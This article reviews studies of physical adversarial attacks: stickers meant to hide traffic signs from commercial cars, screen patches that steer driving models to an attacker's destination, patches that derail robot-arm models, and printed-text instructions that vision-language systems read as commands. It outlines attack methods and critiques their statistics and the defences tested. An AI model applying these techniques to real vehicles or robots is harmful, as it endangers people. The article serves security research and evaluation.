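Five years later, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent cars to test how widely such results hold. They list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't say which four they tested. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both, giving five car-sign pairs.

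Wang and colleagues tried to hide the signs with stickers, using the 2017 method of Eykholt's group and two later ones, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). All three had worked on models other than the one used to compute the stickers. They computed each attack against YOLOv5 and against Faster R-CNN, which gave 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 combinations, and drove past each altered sign three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign, or just as it passes a speed limit sign, where the new limit starts to apply.

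The cars displayed every clean sign. With the stickers, two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, as originally reported | Success on the commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the car that reads both stop signs and speed limit signs, but that car still read every altered speed limit. FTE's developers had reported fooling a commercial car, but their method failed on all four of these cars.

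Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because none of the developers had published their code, but poor copies can't explain the gap. The rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time against the models used to compute them, rates close to or better than the original figures.

Three runs are very few for judging any one combination. A sticker that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. But the 28 failed combinations add up to 84 failed runs. If each combination had a true success rate of even 10%, and the runs were independent, the chance of 84 failures would be about one in 7,000.

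The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions, as they all took place on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, with the light kept between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. The car drove at 5 miles an hour, the limit there. It takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with less than four seconds at 30 miles an hour. The car therefore had far more time to spot the sign than it would on a road, which probably made the attacks look weaker than they are.

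Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of them.

### Signs the car remembers

While investigating the low success rates, Wang and colleagues found a feature they call spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has driven past that spot. Ordinary object tracking also carries detections from one frame to the next, but typically for no more than three seconds.

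To test for this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, even after a minute. The fourth, which reads only stop signs, never did.

This strengthens the 2017 argument that a car taking a majority vote over successive frames would still recognise an altered stop sign. A car with this kind of memory doesn't need a majority. It only has to detect the sign for a second or less, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed during the whole approach.

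Memory doesn't explain the pattern of results, however. The only car without memory resisted every attack, while the car that missed the stop sign has it. In those two successful combinations, the sticker must have kept the sign hidden from first sight until the car had passed. A simpler explanation for most of the failed attacks is that stickers computed against YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN don't work on the unknown models inside these cars. Wang and colleagues say only that memory may be one major factor.

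### How often does hiding have to work?

Suppose a car takes 60 pictures of a stop sign as it approaches, and a sticker hides the sign in 95% of them. If the frames are independent, the chance that the car misses the sign in every frame is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The attack would therefore nearly always fail against a car that remembers a sign after detecting it once.

Real frames aren't independent. Two pictures taken a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same view, so a sticker that works in one will probably work in the next. If the 60 frames behave like six independent groups of ten, the chance of hiding the sign throughout rises to 0.95⁶, or 74%. If the sticker works either for the whole approach or not at all, the chance is 95%. So to estimate how often the car will miss the sign, we need to know whether the sticker's failures are scattered or all occur at one distance, as well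 as the frame rate.

Wang and colleagues propose a formula that takes some of this into account:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

Here d is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, divided into n equal stretches, and fᵢ is the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack hides the sign. The car's speed is v, and t is how long the system must detect a sign to memorise it. The exponent is the number of chances to memorise the sign in each stretch. For example, a car at 10 metres a second crosses a 5-metre stretch in half a second. If t is a quarter of a second, the system has two chances, and an attack that hides the sign in 80% of frames prevents it from memorising the sign in that stretch with a probability of 0.8² = 64%.

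They printed the three attacks, measured them outdoors from 0 to 30 metres against the models used to compute them, and applied the formula:

| Attack | Average over all frames | Weakest 5-metre stretch | Estimate for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group | 56.8% | 10.0% (at 5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (at 5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (at 15–20 m) | 5.2% |

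All three attacks work poorly over some range of distances, and the car only needs one such range to detect the sign. The attack from Eykholt's group hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but failed as the car came closer.

The estimates in the last column are rough, because they average over speeds from 25 to 35 miles an hour and over t from 0.05 seconds to one second. They depend heavily on t. At 30 miles an hour, the formula gives SIB a 70% chance of success if the car needs a full second to memorise a sign, and less than 0.1% if it needs 0.05 seconds. The cars memorised signs shown for one second, but nobody outside the manufacturers knows how much shorter a time would be enough. The formula also treats the chances as independent, which for small t has the same problem as the 60 frames.

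If the attacker instead wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, the car's memory helps, because one false detection is enough. With five independent chances and a 50% success rate at each, an attacker would hide a sign for the whole approach 3% of the time and plant a false one 97% of the time. SIB can do both, and its estimated success rate on unfamiliar models was 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for making one appear. Wang and colleagues tested only hidden signs on the four cars, so the result for false signs is still a calculation.

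### Steering a car from the car in front

Some newer driving systems use a single network to turn the camera picture and the navigation instructions into a planned path. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attack such systems with a screen on the back of a car driving about 12 metres ahead. They want the victim car to drive normally but end up somewhere the attacker has chosen.

Before the drive, the attacker computes a set of patches, each of which makes the driving model steer at one of five angles, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. To make the patches robust, the optimisation alternates between two steps. The first changes the background and navigation signals, within limits, to weaken the patch as much as possible, and the second changes the patch to overcome this. The method therefore optimises the patch against unfavourable conditions instead of averaging over random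 ones, as EOT does.

During the drive, a rear-facing camera on the attacker's car measures the victim car's position and heading, and software picks the patch that would bring it back to the attacker's route. In one example, the victim car was supposed to turn left at a junction, but the attacker wanted it to go straight. When it began to drift left, the screen switched to a patch for steering 6 degrees right. After the car had crossed the junction, the screen returned to the patch for driving straight.

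The main tests ran two driving models, SimLingo and TCP, in the CARLA driving simulator. An attack counted as successful if the victim came within a few metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit.

| Junctions on the route | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Two | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Three | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

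The individual patches were much less reliable than the attack as a whole. After a switch to a new patch, the victim's steering changed in the intended direction only about 73% of the time with SimLingo and 78% with TCP. But the attacker can see when the victim doesn't respond, and can try again for as long as the two cars stay together. By contrast, an attempt to hide a stop sign from a car that remembers what it has detected fails if the car detects the sign even once.

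The attacker needs to know the driving model's weights or have a very similar model. Patches computed on one version of TCP also worked on two others, though the victim didn't finish the attacker's route in two of eight tests. Sun and colleagues don't describe a run in which the lead car drove the same routes with a blank screen, which would show how much of the effect comes from the patches and how much from a tendency to follow the car in front.

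The tests varied the light and the weather, which few patch experiments have done. On one route, the attack worked fully in 11 of 14 simulated conditions. It failed twice in heavy rain, which blurred the patch, and once under a cloudy sunset, when low sunlight reflected off the back of the lead car and shifted the patch's colours.

The physical test was much more modest. The victim was a small model car running TCP, and the attacker's car carried a phone as its screen. The test used two indoor settings with different floors and lighting. The victim was instructed to go straight, and without a patch its average steering angle was within 1.5 degrees of zero. In one setting, the average was 20.5 degrees to the left with the left patch and 13.1 degrees to the right with the right patch. In the other setting, the right patch produced 10 degrees. The patches can therefore steer a physical car through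 its camera, but the experiment did not divert one to another destination.

### An LGS test with a different filter

Sun and colleagues chose LGS as the defence to test because it is fast enough for driving. It added about 11 milliseconds per frame, and a system that processes 20 frames a second has 50 milliseconds to do all its work on each frame. A defence that cleans images with a diffusion model would take about 200 milliseconds.

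Sun and colleagues ran TCP on 14 routes with one junction each. The attack brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 13 routes without LGS and on nine with it. One of the five failures with LGS was on a route that had also failed without it. In the other four, the victim completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route and drifted off near the end. After filtering, the patch still had 10.3 times the gradient magnitude of the background around it. Sun and colleagues conclude that LGS barely hinders the attack, which they attribute to having optimised it to withstand bad conditions.

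But the filter they describe is different from the LGS of 2018. It finds the regions with the strongest gradients and applies Gaussian smoothing, an ordinary blur, with windows of 3 pixels. The 2018 filter darkens high-contrast windows of 15 by 15 pixels and can turn much of a patch black, which a blur never does.

The blur also seems to have been extremely weak. Sun and colleagues give its standard deviation as 0.2. If that is in pixels, as is usual, each neighbouring pixel gets a weight of about

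$$e^{-1/(2 \times 0.2^2)} = e^{-12.5} \approx 0.000004$$

relative to the centre. A white pixel surrounded by black ones would lose less than a hundredth of one brightness level in 255, so the filter would leave an ordinary picture unchanged. In that case, it's no surprise that the patch kept its strong gradients, and the optimisation needn't have had anything to do with it. The four extra failures would then need another explanation. They may be chance, since 14 routes are few and small differences can add up over a drive, or the code may blur more than the paper states.

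Their threshold is also a percentile, set at 98, so the filter blurs only the 2% of the picture with the highest values. A patch that covers more than 2% of the picture would keep part of its pattern even under a strong blur.

We can't work out from the factor of 10.3 how well the original LGS would have worked. If the background's normalised gradient averaged 0.02, the patch's would average about 0.21, twice the threshold, and LGS would remove almost half of the patch's brightness. With a background average of 0.005, the patch would average 0.05 and LGS would leave it unchanged. Sun and colleagues list Gaussian blur among the random changes they used when computing patches, but not the darkening that LGS does, so the original LGS might have stopped more of these attacks. Attackers who had included the darkening in their optimisation, as Chiang's group did in 2020, would probably have got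 past LGS.

### Robot arms that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes a camera picture and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and outputs the robot's next movement. OpenVLA, an open model and the target of most of these experiments, cuts the picture into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and feeds these lists to a language model with the instruction. The language model's output becomes a command for the arm and gripper. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the process repeats.

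Errors can build up in this loop, because a wrong movement changes what the camera sees next. The conditions also suit a patch better than a road does, because a patch on a workbench can stay in view of a fixed camera for the whole task. A car passes a sign in a few seconds and sees it from constantly changing distances.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assume that the attacker sees only the start of a task, by default the first 40 frames. The attack has two parts:

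1. Use the model's attention map, which shows how strongly the words of the instruction draw on each part of the picture, to find the most influential place for the patch.
2. Compute a patch there that moves the attention for words such as "bottle" away from the bottle, and pushes the arm towards a direction that would bend its path sharply.

The attacker chooses the direction by extending the arm's path along each of 100 random directions and picking the one that produces the sharpest bend. This requires access to the model's internals.

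They printed a patch 18 centimetres square and put it in the workspace of a real robot arm running OpenVLA, with a camera overhead. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

| Task | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put the bottle into the pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move the toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. But a rigid support kept the patch roughly facing the camera, and Wang, Han and colleagues don't report deliberately varying the viewpoint or light. The trials therefore show that a printed patch can make a robot fail its task under favourable conditions, but not how far someone could turn the patch or dim the room before the patch stopped working.

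They also don't report a trial with an ordinary printed card in the same place, which could cause some failures by itself. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured the effect of a harmless picture in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the tasks with no patch in view and 39.5% with the picture there. On the longest tasks, failures rose from 46.3% to 67.0%. A harmless card would have to do much more damage than that to explain the real arm's fall from 72% to 12%, so most of that effect probably came from the computed pattern. The control matters a great deal for weaker attacks. With one older method, adapted to work without access to the model's internals, OpenVLA failed 42.3% of the tasks, hardly more than the 39.5% it failed with the harmless picture.

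Han and colleagues' own method makes patches that look like ordinary pictures, and can work using only the robot's predicted movements. It generates random variations of a patch, submits each to the model and measures how far the predicted movement is from the one the attacker wants. If the average error is 0.6, the next patch moves away from a variation with an error of 0.8 and towards one with an error of 0.4. These patches made OpenVLA fail 86.0% of the simulated tasks. Han and colleagues also printed patches for a real Franka arm filmed by one fixed camera, and report that the patches repeatedly produced the intended movements.

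Simple filters did little against the patches of Wang, Han and colleagues in simulation. The average failure rate was 81.0% without a filter, 79.2% with JPEG compression and 80.2% with a moderate Gaussian blur. The attackers hadn't taken either filter into account.

### Does a patch carry over to another robot model?

The sign stickers mostly failed on commercial cars, whose models the attacker didn't know. Patches for robots have transferred better, at least between related models. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used OpenVLA to compute one universal patch covering 5% of the picture, then tested it on OpenVLA-oft, a faster version with different fine-tuning. The patch lowered OpenVLA-oft's success rate on the simulated tasks from 98.25% to 5.75%. Patches made with earlier methods lowered it to between 41.25% and 69.25%.

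Instead of aiming at a particular wrong movement, the method tries to change the features that the model extracts from the picture. Lu, Yu and colleagues assume that the features of the target model are roughly a linear function of those of the attacker's model. If A is the matrix that converts one set into the other, then

$$\| \Delta g \| \ge \sigma_{min}(A)\, \| \Delta z \| - \varepsilon$$

where Δz is the change that the patch causes in the attacker's model and Δg the change in the target. The number σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can stretch a change, and ε allows for whatever the linear function misses. With a factor of 0.5, a change of 10 and an ε of 2, the target's features must change by at least 3. If A shrinks even one kind of change to nothing, however, the factor is zero and the inequality guarantees nothing. The measurements in *When Robots Obey the Patch* show that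 the best-matched features of two models agree closely and that a linear function explains about 65% of the variation. Neither finding tells us the smallest factor, so the formula is better as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee that it works.

The patch's effect varied a lot with how closely the target was related to the model used to compute the patch. On versions of OpenVLA-oft trained separately for each group of tasks, the patch reduced the task success rate from 97.00% to 43.50%. When Lu, Yu and colleagues computed the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, the success rate on simulated tasks fell only to 40.25% for the jointly trained target and 61.50% for the separately trained ones. They label these last results "physical", after the recordings, although the tasks were still simulated. All these targets descend from OpenVLA, so they are much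 easier to attack than an unknown commercial system would be.

### Signs that work by being read

Models that understand written instructions can be attacked more simply, by putting an instruction on a sign. CHAI, published in 2025, does this with printed text in view of the camera. The text works because the model reads it, so it doesn't need the fine, noisy detail that LGS looks for. Small, dense lettering might set off the filter, since letters have sharp edges. But if the strokes are 20 pixels wide, a window rarely contains more than one edge, and LGS leaves a single sharp edge alone. Even where LGS does darken the edges of a large letter, the word may stay readable. A filter strong enough to erase text would also erase the real road signs and labels that the machine is supposed to read. The pixels of a false instruction can look exactly like those of a real one, so a defence based on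 image gradients does very little against this attack, and the machine would need some way to decide whose written instructions to follow.
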